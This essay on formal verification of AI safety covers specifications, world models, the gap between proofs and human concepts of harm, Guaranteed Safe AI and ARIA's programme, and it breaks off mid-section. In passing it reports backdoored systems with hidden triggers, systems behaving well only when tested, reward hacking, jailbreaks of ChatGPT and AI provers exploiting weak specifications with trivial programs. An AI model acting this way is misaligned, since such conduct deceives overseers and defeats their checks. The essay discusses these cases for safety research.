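# Formal specifications and human concepts: what a proof about an AI system's behaviour can guarantee

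## What a proof about an AI system establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that a computer can check step by step. The proof shows that a system has a stated property, called the specification, in every case that a model of the system covers. The specification is written in a language with an exact meaning, so any given behaviour of the system either satisfies it or does not. Engineers have long used formal verification on processors, compilers and operating system kernels, where one rare fault can be very expensive.

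Some AI researchers want to prove that a robot will not injure anyone, or that a chatbot will not give harmful advice. But nobody has a formal definition of "injure" or "harmful" that covers all the ways people use these words. Someone has to write a definition, and the proof then covers only what that definition includes. The proof could be correct even if the definition leaves out much of what people mean by harm.

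### Proofs and tests

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes tests, which check a program on finitely many inputs, from proofs, which cover every possible input. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, which is too many to test one by one. A proof covers them all by reasoning from the code, much as a proof in geometry covers all triangles without anyone drawing them.

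Even extensive testing may not predict how an AI system will behave after release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that this inference no longer holds if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They also note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

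Proofs used to take too much work for most software. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort of verifying seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware), at roughly twenty person-years. That has changed quickly. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof about what an AI system does among people needs more components than these proofs about ordinary programs.

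### What has to be right

A specification for a sorting program relates inputs to outputs, so proving that the program meets it doesn't require a description of the outside world. But "no pedestrian gets hurt" relates a machine's outputs to what then happens on the street. Proving it requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings, with assumptions such as how fast people walk and how well the brakes grip. A program called the verifier then proves that the specification holds relative to that model. The result may be a guarantee that no violation occurs or an upper bound on the probability of one.

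Dalrymple and colleagues, whose Guaranteed Safe AI framework combines these parts, give a simple way to adjust a guarantee for an unreliable model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, over n steps. If a proof shows that the system always satisfies the specification in the model, then in reality it does so with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and n is a thousand, this bound is about 0.999. The system may therefore violate the specification in up to about one in a thousand such runs, solely because the model may be wrong, even though the proof allows no exceptions.

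The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the library proofs, Lim and colleagues include the statement of the theorem, the model of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker together with the platform it runs on. The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, but they are outside the trusted base because nobody has to read them if the checker is sound. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code (for one family of processors), some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that behaves as modelled. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, so it does not rule out an attacker inferring a secret from how long an operation takes. seL4's developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead, since a fault in the proof checker is much less likely.

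Computer checking of proofs is now close to fully reliable, as a recent result in mathematics shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof within a day, and that two further tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement itself was checked differently, by experts in Lean and in number theory who had read it and judged it to be the right one.

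A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem states what was intended. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for zero-knowledge proofs (a cryptographic technique), therefore includes theorem statements in the trusted base, the parts of a system that are assumed to be correct. A proof of a vacuous or misstated theorem can pass the checker without establishing the intended property. For example, "Every robot that is both moving and standing still is harmless" is true only because no such robot exists, so proving it does not show that any actual robot is harmless.

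### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers the question "Was the right end product realized?" Verification tests compare the product with an approved set of requirements, while validation tests try it under realistic conditions to find out whether it suits the people who will use it. Validating a formal specification means checking that it captures what people meant.

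A small example from Lahiri shows why a proof cannot establish that a specification matches what the user wanted. Someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, should it return 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4? Either reading is easy to specify, and a verifier could prove a program correct for either one. Only the person who asked knows which they meant, and Lahiri concludes that the user is the only judge of whether a specification is correct.

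In some fields, technical standards record what users intend, but there is no comparable standard for harm. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, names the remaining risk as "a correct proof of a wrong specification". Its proposed defence is for a human to review the specification against the relevant technical standard.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a reasonable time with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer puts into the system, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. In these terms,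 a proof can show that the revealed specification matches the design specification, to the extent that the world model is accurate. It doesn't show that the design specification matches the ideal one, which is a question for validation.

### Too permissive, too strict

The extension of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies. Take the cases to be all the trips a robot might make. Let H be the human concept, "a trip that harms no bystander", and let S be the specification that is supposed to capture it. Each has an extension, and the mismatch is the set of trips on which S and H give different verdicts. (This pretends that people have a definite verdict on every trip, which is false for a vague word like "harm", but the simplification does little damage here.)

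A specification is too permissive if it accepts cases that people would reject. Lim and colleagues construct an example with a small library that reads data in chunks. The specification comes from a test routine that opens the data, reads once and closes it. A verifier can prove that this routine does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The library still has a bug, because it limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount still unread. A program that twice requests 40 bytes from 64 bytes of data therefore reads 16 bytes past the end. The specification covered only one read, although reading twice is legitimate.

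Expert review does not reliably catch specifications that are too weak. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

A permissive specification is dangerous because verification doesn't reveal the problem. The system is still certified, and people may relax other precautions as a result. The danger is greater if the system is also optimising for something, because the unwanted behaviours that the specification allows may be the ones that score highest. In an example Rudner and Toner mention, the search for points led a boat in a racing video game to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire and never finishing the race,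 because this earned the most points.

A specification that is too strict rejects cases that people would accept. Meeting it makes a system less useful, and in the extreme case a robot can satisfy any rule about bystanders by never leaving the depot. Excessive strictness is easier to notice than excessive looseness, since proofs fail for systems that seem fine and customers complain about a robot that will not move. Lahiri calls a specification complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour and sound if it does not reject correct behaviour. A real specification can easily be neither, because it can be too loose in one place and too strict in another.

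### A bound with two terms

Let P be probability over the trips that the system will actually make. Any trip that violates H either violates S as well or satisfies S, so

P(H violated) = P(S violated and H violated) + P(S satisfied and H violated).

The first term on the right counts only some of the trips that violate S, so it can be no larger than P(S violated). Hence

**P(H violated) ≤ P(S violated) + P(S satisfied and H violated).**

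The inequality is loose by P(S violated and H satisfied), the probability that a trip breaks the rule but hurts nobody. This part of the mismatch, where the rule is too strict, makes the bound pessimistic but still correct.

A proof limits only the first term. The second term is how often the system ends up in the too-permissive part of the mismatch, and because it depends on H, no argument about S alone can limit it. Whoever writes S also decides how the risk divides between the two terms. If S accepts everything, a one-line proof shows that the first term is zero, and the second term is then the entire risk of harm. A very small proven number therefore means little unless one knows how demanding the specification was.

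### An invented example: the delivery robot

In a hypothetical example, a company runs delivery robots on city pavements under the instruction "do not harm bystanders". Its engineers formalise this as "contact force never above 50 newtons", about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. They prove that the robots violate this rule on at most one trip in a million. Suppose the world model is accurate, so that the figure holds on real streets.

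The company then asks a panel of people to review 10,000 trips that complied with the rule. The panel judges that someone came to harm on 20 of them. On one of those 20, the robot touched nobody, but it came silently round a corner and startled a person into the road, where a bicycle hit them.

The first term of the bound, which is proved, is at most 0.000001. The second, which is not, is 20/10,000, or 0.002, multiplied by the probability that a trip complies, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. Together they give 0.002001. In a million trips, the company should expect at most one contact above the limit and about 2,000 trips on which people would say that a bystander was harmed.

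If the engineers improved the proof a thousandfold, to one violation in a billion trips, the bound would fall from 0.002001 to 0.002000001, or by about 0.05%. A rule about speed near blind corners would help far more, even if it prevented only a tenth of the cases in which pedestrians are startled.

The company also knows the proved number better than the second one. The proved number holds for every trip the model covers, while the second is an estimate from a sample. Finding 20 cases in 10,000 trips is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 31 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Even if the panel had found no harm, the company could have ruled out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the proved number. Getting the second number down to one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million reviewed trips without any harm. The estimate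 also depends on how the robots drove when the panel watched them. If the company retrains them to deliver faster under the same 50-newton rule, they may take corners at higher speed. The rate of harm could then rise from 20 to 200 in 10,000 even though the proved bound still held.

The same rule is too strict in other cases. A pedestrian who leans on a parked robot to tie a shoelace may press on it with 60 newtons of force. Nobody is hurt, but the trip counts as a violation. For the proof to hold, the engineers might have to build a robot that backs away from anyone who comes near.

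### Four positions on the second term

One can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about what to do next. There are four main positions:

- Prove safety against a written specification anyway, since an explicit guarantee about part of the risk is better than none and the specification can improve.
- Give up on specifying human concepts, because whatever anyone writes down will leave a large second term.
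- Write specifications in which words like "harm" never appear, so that people and the formal text have little to disagree about.
- Bring human and machine concepts together first, and only then state specifications in terms of them.

They disagree on three questions. The first is whether definitions converge as people use and correct them. If they do, the second term shrinks over time and it makes sense to start early with an imperfect specification; otherwise, the pessimists have the better case. The second question is how often formal statements miss their intended meaning even in mathematics, where concepts are about as precise as they get. The third is what, if anything, a proof can establish about a constraint whose central word has borderline cases that competent speakers cannot settle.

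## The case for proving safety against a written specification

Guaranteed Safe AI is the most fully worked-out plan of this kind. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed it in May 2024. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark have all warned that advanced AI could escape human control. The group thinks developers of powerful AI should have to meet strict safety standards before anyone may use their systems, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They do not think anyone can write a complete definition of harm today, but they argue that a guarantee about part of what people care about is already worth having, and that testing cannot provide one as strong.

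In their definition, a Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that it satisfies a specification relative to a world model. Three conditions apply:

- The specification encodes the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier delivers a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or something comparable.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where it has to simplify, it should err towards including too many possibilities.

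An appendix defines this formally. A policy π is a rule by which the system picks its next action from everything it has observed and done so far, and m is a world model. The specification ψ gives every pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no violation occurs. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set, say above 0.999999. The formal definition allows ψ to be any function with values between 0 and 1, even one that always returns 1 and so passes every system. Only the condition about the risks society accepts excludes such a function, and nobody can prove that a formula meets that condition.

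### Why testing is not enough

Testing can show that a system is dangerous, but passing tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, may not find the inputs that cause it. Someone may also have planted a backdoor, which makes the system misbehave when it receives a hidden trigger, and cryptographic methods can make a backdoor practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. Attackers keep looking for harmful inputs after release. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that users build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, in far more combinations than any test can cover.

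Relying on test results also means assuming that later inputs will resemble the test inputs. A system may detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. Inputs may also drift over the years, partly because powerful AI changes the conditions in which it works.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers had an easy specification, because everyone agrees on whether a bridge has collapsed.

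Tests have one advantage over proofs, because people can judge the results by applying the human concept directly. A panel watching a delivery robot, for example, can decide whether anybody came to harm without using a formula. In the bound P(H violated) ≤ P(S violated) + P(S satisfied and H violated), H is the human concept and S is the specification. The argument against testing is convincing for the first term on the right, where a proof gives far stronger assurance. The second term covers cases in which the system complies and someone still gets hurt, and assessing it requires people's verdicts.

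### Errors in the world model

Such a proof concerns a model, and a common objection is that the real world will differ from it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's co-authors, accepts this but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, whatever follows from it is also true. Similarly, the model does not have to predict what a pedestrian will do if it includes everything a pedestrian might do and the proof holds for each possibility. During operation, a monitor can compare sensor readings with what the model allows and switch to a more cautious backup system when they disagree.

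Some chance of error remains, for which Dalrymple and colleagues gave the bound (1 − ε)^n over n steps, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at each step. The first step goes as modelled with probability at least 1 − ε, the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)^2, and so on. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the result is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. A proof that allows no exceptions therefore leaves up to a 9.5% chance of a violation in the real world. After 10,000 steps the guaranteed probability is only about 0.37. (Strictly, ε has to hold at each step given that the model was right until then. Without that assumption, adding up the chances of error gives the slightly weaker bound 1 − nε, which is 0.9 in the first case.)

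One remedy is to verify the system for only a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. Ten periods of 1,000 steps carry as much total risk as one run of 10,000 steps if nothing changes in between, but operators can use the breaks to correct the model.

The formula does not cover errors in the specification. It is a lower bound on the probability that S holds. The corresponding bound for the human concept is

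**P(H satisfied) ≥ (1 − ε)^n − P(S satisfied and H violated).**

If the world model is perfect, ε is zero and the first term on the right is 1, but the second term doesn't change. In the case of the delivery robot that startled a pedestrian into the road, a perfect world model would predict the whole sequence, including the injury. The proof that the robot satisfies the 50-newton rule would still hold, because the robot touched nobody.

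Adding a second small error rate for the specification, alongside ε, would not fix this. ε caps the chance of an error at each step whatever the system does, but no such cap applies to a gap in the specification. The same gap is present on every trip and for every robot that shares the rule, and how often it leads to harm depends on the robot's behaviour, as with the robots retrained to deliver faster.

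Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining an outcome as harmful if a group of wise people would hypothetically judge it so. This would move the problem from the specification to the world model, which would have to predict those people's verdicts. Then ε would cover the error, but it is hard to see what would justify an ε of 0.0001 for that prediction.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues sort specifications into eight levels by how much safety each would bring if it worked. They do not factor in how difficult each level is to reach. The levels also differ in who or what decides what a word like "harm" means.

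| Level | Specification | Who or what fixes the meaning of "harm" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody; the system's training determines its behaviour |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition | The judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | The interpreting model |
| 3 | Hand-written logic for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The engineers, usually by choosing something measurable |
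| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks for certain human concepts | The networks, and through them the training examples |
| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit | The AI system proposes a meaning and the auditors accept or reject it |
| 6 | Hand-written logic for comprehensive properties | The authors, with a great deal of effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The text itself |

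For the delivery robot, level 1 is the panel that reviews trips. Its members would count the startled pedestrian as harmed, but they produce no text that a proof could use. At level 2, the text is "do not harm bystanders", and a language model determines case by case what it covers. This rule is as broad as it would be in ordinary speech, but its effective meaning may change whenever the model changes.

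The 50-newton rule belongs to level 3. It has an exact meaning because the engineers replaced the human concept with a measurable quantity. Level 4 specifications include the human concept. For example, the logic might require that the robot never cause anyone to be hurt, and a neural network would decide who counts as hurt. A proof can then cover the logic and the network's output. Whether that output matches people's judgment depends on the training examples and on how the network generalizes from them to new cases.

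At level 5, AI systems might write definitions of smaller notions, such as "contact", "startle" and "block the way", for people to audit one by one. Auditors can read each part, but they also have to notice what is missing, which is hard. In Lahiri's example, expert reviewers approved a specification that a program can satisfy by always returning an empty list. At level 6, people write the whole text themselves, perhaps starting from one of the existing formal definitions of harm. Level 7 is the only level at which the second term of the bound is zero by definition.

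Much of the near-term work in the paper needs no more than level 3, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The paper also recommends specifying whole systems, since the parts can be harder to define. Nobody knows how to formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian by a car's cameras, but a rule that the car must not hit one is much easier to write. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, plus a smaller core specification for unplanned situations. This near-term work is the most persuasive part of the paper's case, because its guarantees have value even if no one ever gets beyond level 3.

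### Concessions and replies

Proponents concede much of what critics say about open-ended systems. Their example is a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to identify its beliefs. Harm is also a vague concept, and people disagree about edge cases. Measurable proxies for harm may work well in ordinary conditions but fail once a system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human choices is also limited, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions (formulas that score outcomes).

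One reply is to use several specifications at once. Suppose the delivery company keeps its force limit and adds a speed limit at blind corners and a minimum distance from people. Of 20 harmful trips in 10,000, the corner rule might prevent 12 and the distance rule another 5. The second term would then fall from 0.002 to 0.0003. But a trip now fails if it breaks any of the three rules, and on a crowded pavement the robot may be unable to move.

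A distribution over specifications, which gives each candidate a probability, needs more care. Say the company has three definitions of harm, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a robot violates only the last one, on 5% of its trips. The average violation rate is 0.5%, which may look acceptable, but if the last definition is the right one, the robot harms someone on 5% of its trips. Requiring a low rate under each definition separately avoids this. Neither method helps with a harm that every candidate leaves out, such as robots blocking wheelchair ramps if no one thought of it.

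The answer to Goodhart's law is that a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely. A score such as "points earned" has no upper limit, so a system that maximises it can always gain by going further. If the score has a maximum, or the rule sets a threshold, the system gains nothing more after reaching it. This works for the specification, but the robot also has a job. If its makers train it to deliver as fast as possible, training will favour the fastest behaviour that the rule permits. The robot could fully satisfy the 50-newton rule and still take blind corners at speed. For this answer to work, the job needs a limit too, such as "deliver within 40 minutes".

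Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases on which two candidate specifications differ. This could save a lot of human effort. If a person's verdict on each case rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten verdicts are enough to narrow 1,000 candidates down to about one. But the procedure only compares candidates with each other, so it can't detect a mistake they all share, and the remaining candidate may still be wrong.

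It also requires AI systems that write good candidate specifications, and their record is mixed. On VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code at the first attempt for 92% of the problems but a correct specification for only 48%, according to figures quoted in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Newer models may well do better, but these problems have a clear right answer, unlike "do not harm bystanders".

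The paper's last argument is that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal somewhere, so the difficulty is not peculiar to this one. That is less true of language models, which people can instruct in words. Dalrymple himself has moved in this direction. In a 2026 dialogue, Vals's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he calls natural language the most effective way for people to tell language models how to be, rather than writing reward specifications directly. He was talking about how to train models, so his view leaves room for proofs about what they do afterwards. But it does mean that someone can reject formal specifications without supplying a different formula.

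### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple also directed an attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme's first thesis, from 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. To challenge the claim that real-world safety cannot be formally specified, Dalrymple wanted a tool that would let experts on power grids or epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians.

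The larger hope was that a demonstration would convince governments and companies that gatekeepers could make advanced AI safe within 15 years, and could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. They might then agree to use powerful AI only in this form.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that every recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA later cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus.

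Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published the second thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* confirms that the £18 million meant for machine learning went instead to tooling, which is software that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formal models and proofs. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

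Ammann also writes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the tooling money therefore goes to helping people say what they want and audit what the AI agents wrote, for example by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another strand is about how groups who disagree about acceptable risk could settle on a specification, with the goal of getting "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

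By moving to cybersecurity, the programme has postponed the hardest test of its original claim. Specifications for secure software mostly concern memory, secrets and protocols, and contain few words like "harm". ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons, so the change is not evidence that specifying real-world safety failed. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

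### When proofs cost about a dollar

In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes a version of the plan that avoids proofs about neural networks. People write a specification, and an AI system writes an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets it. A checker of about 300 lines of code then confirms the proof, and the neural network itself is never deployed. Tegmark reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification.

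These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on thousands of formal specifications, in most cases with five attempts at each. They count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models succeeded. The best single model solved 18% of tasks in Lean, 31% in Rust and 67.5% in Dafny.

On the VeriContest benchmark, GPT-5.5 proved 14% of the programs correct at the first attempt when given both the code and the specification. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark, in about 35 hours and at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Claude worked in Lean and could submit up to 40 versions of each proof. In a second run, a cheaper model tried every theorem first and Claude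 tried only those it failed to prove, which reduced the recorded cost to 48 cents per proof. The team does not yet know how far these results apply to its customers' software, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

Specifications have not improved as quickly. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful results, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations of the original specifications. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one, which the rules permitted.

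Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how easily this happens. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list. Its specification is called "MaxCorrect" but requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. They also reran another group's method for producing verified code on a standard set of Python problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs came with no statement of what the result should be. In their own system, which makes every program refer to a written specification, 11.5% of verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed tests that the system had not seen. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, though some of the failures may have other causes.

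A specification can also define the correct result but omit something else users need. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that wrote verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. When its developers ran the 52 programs on the original tests, 44 took too long, 2 used too much memory and only 6 passed.

Such gaps matter more when proofs are cheap. Suppose a company has an AI system write 1,000 verified programs. At the average cost in the VeriContest run, $1.35 per proof, the proofs cost $1,350. If an expert needs an hour to review each specification and charges $100, the review costs $100,000, or nearly 99% of the total. A company under pressure to save money will try to cut the review first. Experts who spent years on a proof had many chances to notice a problem in the specification. An AI agent that finishes in three minutes, and whose only task is to get the proof accepted,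 may never report one.

The low price of proofs also strengthens the case for using them now. If re-proving a program costs a dollar, its developers can change the specification and know by the next day whether the program still complies. They can also try a stricter rule to see what fails. This makes it practical to start with a poor specification and improve it, as long as somebody notices its flaws.

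## The case that human concepts will not fit into a specification

However easy proofs become to produce, someone still has to write down what to prove. Critics of provably safe AI doubt that anyone can do this for the properties that matter most, such as never harming anyone. Some think harm depends on too many facts about the world to specify. Others think the word has no exact meaning, or that even a nearly perfect definition becomes dangerous once a capable system searches for the plans that score best under it.

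### Three kinds of specifiability

Dougherty, in *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a career guide from 2021, asks how the attempt to specify a safe AI system might end, and distinguishes three outcomes:

- **Formally specifiable safety:** people write down what safety is, and then find a version of it that a computer can work with.
- **Informally specifiable safety:** people write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but never find a computable version.
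- **Nonspecifiable safety:** nobody ever writes it down.

For a delivery robot, "contact force never above 50 newtons" is a formal specification. "No trip that a group of wise people would judge harmful" is an informal one, because philosophers can discuss it but no program can compute the group's verdict. If safety is nonspecifiable, people will still recognise harm when they see it but will never agree on a written definition of safety.

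Formal verification applies only to safety properties that can be formally specified. A verifier derives conclusions by fixed rules for rewriting symbols, so those rules have to cover every term in the specification. They cannot cover "wise people" unless someone supplies a formal model of the term. Stuart Russell, who argues for "provably beneficial" AI, has sketched the kind of theorem he hopes for, which Dougherty quotes. Under this theorem, a machine's behaviour would very probably be very close "in value (for humans)" to the best possible behaviour. A mathematician could reason about that statement on paper, but a proof checker could not check it until someone had defined value for humans.

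Rohin Shah, who summarised the guide for a newsletter on AI alignment, wrote that apparently no one expected safety to be formally specifiable in practice, not even Russell's own research centre. That was too sweeping even then if it included narrow properties, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. The division applies better to individual properties than to safety as a whole.

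Dougherty concedes that the line between formal and informal may also depend partly on tools, since a formalisation that takes ten times too much work is impractical. AI systems that reduce this work by writing the formal text should therefore turn some informal specifications into formal ones, but they won't help where people have no definition to translate.

Dougherty put the probability that expertise in verification tools is not a path to preventing AI catastrophes at between two thirds and three quarters. One reason was a 1995 remark by Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods. Hoare had expected large programs to fail for lack of proofs, but found that failures nearly always came from poor management or poor analysis of requirements, meaning that people had not worked out what the program should do.

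### Predicting harm and defining it

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson published a critique of plans for provably safe AI. One of the plans it criticised was in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which proposes building advanced AI so that it provably satisfies requirements written by people, and calls this the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. Dickson's main example was a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA to order, with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful.

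Such a proof would require predicting what a virus with any given genome does to a human body, possibly over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A sequence can also do harm in other ways, for instance if someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert it into a person's cells.

Most of this argument is about the world model. If everyone agreed that a sequence is harmful when it could kill at least one in a thousand people infected with it, the definition would be clear, but nobody could calculate which sequences meet it. In Dickson's other main example, a chatbot that never spreads misinformation, the difficulty is the definition. An authentic photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and it is unclear whether that counts as misinformation. Simulating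 every reader's mind would show what they came to believe, but somebody would still have to decide which of those beliefs to blame on the chatbot.

Dickson also compares these plans with what engineers have proved so far. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain software faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

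Omohundro answered in the comments that he wanted a governing body, rather than the synthesiser, to decide which sequences are harmful and digitally sign those it considers safe. The synthesiser would build only signed sequences, and its hardware would erase the cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Where nobody can tell what is safe, he would keep people away from the system until its maker had shown it to be safe. He also denied ever saying that formal methods can guarantee any safety property one might want.

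This is a good answer, but it replaces the theorem Dickson attacked with a different one, "The machine builds no unsigned sequence", which does not include the concept of harm. People decide what is harmful when they sign, and the proof cannot cover their mistakes. If they wrongly approved one request in 100,000, a machine that handled a million requests would build ten harmful sequences, each with a valid signature. That would still be a great improvement on today's synthesisers, which Omohundro says anyone can buy for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what they make.

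It is less clear how to specify that a program will have no harmful side effects. Another commenter imagined a program that sends ordinary requests over the internet, one of which triggers an unknown bug in somebody's old database server. A rule that the program must never contact another computer is easy to write, but it makes the program useless for most purposes. Anything looser seems to require a list of every system the program might contact and every way each could fail.

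Omohundro also thinks physicists already have complete laws for everything in everyday life, so exact models of the world are possible in principle. Others in the discussion disputed this. If he is right, such models would help with prediction but not with defining terms like "harm", which does not appear in the laws of physics.

### From a property to the real world

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, locates the difficulty in the steps between what people want and what happens. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs against general properties, and says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. His talk separates four levels, which might look like this for a delivery robot:

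| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Property: what should always or never be true | The robot never harms a bystander |
| Specification: what the system does | It brakes whenever its sensors detect an object within two metres |
| Implementation: what actually does it | The braking code |
| Reality | A child runs out on a wet pavement |

(Hatfield-Dodds uses "specification" for a description of the system's behaviour. In Guaranteed Safe AI the word means a formal version of the property itself.)

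A proof can show that the braking code does what its description requires. Proving that braking at two metres keeps bystanders from harm would also require a formal definition of "harms a bystander" and a model of children and wet pavements. Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model and a safety specification have only "moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the model fits the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

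That understates the value of a written model. Engineers who ask what could go wrong also rely on assumptions, and writing the assumptions down lets other people find the false ones. But he is right that someone still has to justify the assumptions.

He also argues that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. Tegmark avoids this problem by having the network write an ordinary program and deploying only that program. Hatfield-Dodds replies to such proposals that ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the things it does best, so some tasks will still need neural networks. Those tasks probably include many that depend on human concepts. For example, nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that detects whether a pedestrian in a video is frightened, but a neural network can learn to do it from examples.

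Simpler properties are available inside the software. In the discussion of *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a developer of testing tools suggested checking that every number in a layer of a neural network is finite. A violation shows that something has gone wrong and the system may be unsafe, but finding no violations doesn't show that it is safe. Another participant doubted that anyone would find clean safety properties for whole systems, and preferred to test against learned models of safety that everyone treats as imperfect.

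### A theorem about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a much stronger claim: that information theory proves a complete specification of harm impossible.

The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the answer to a question is "yes" with probability p, its entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

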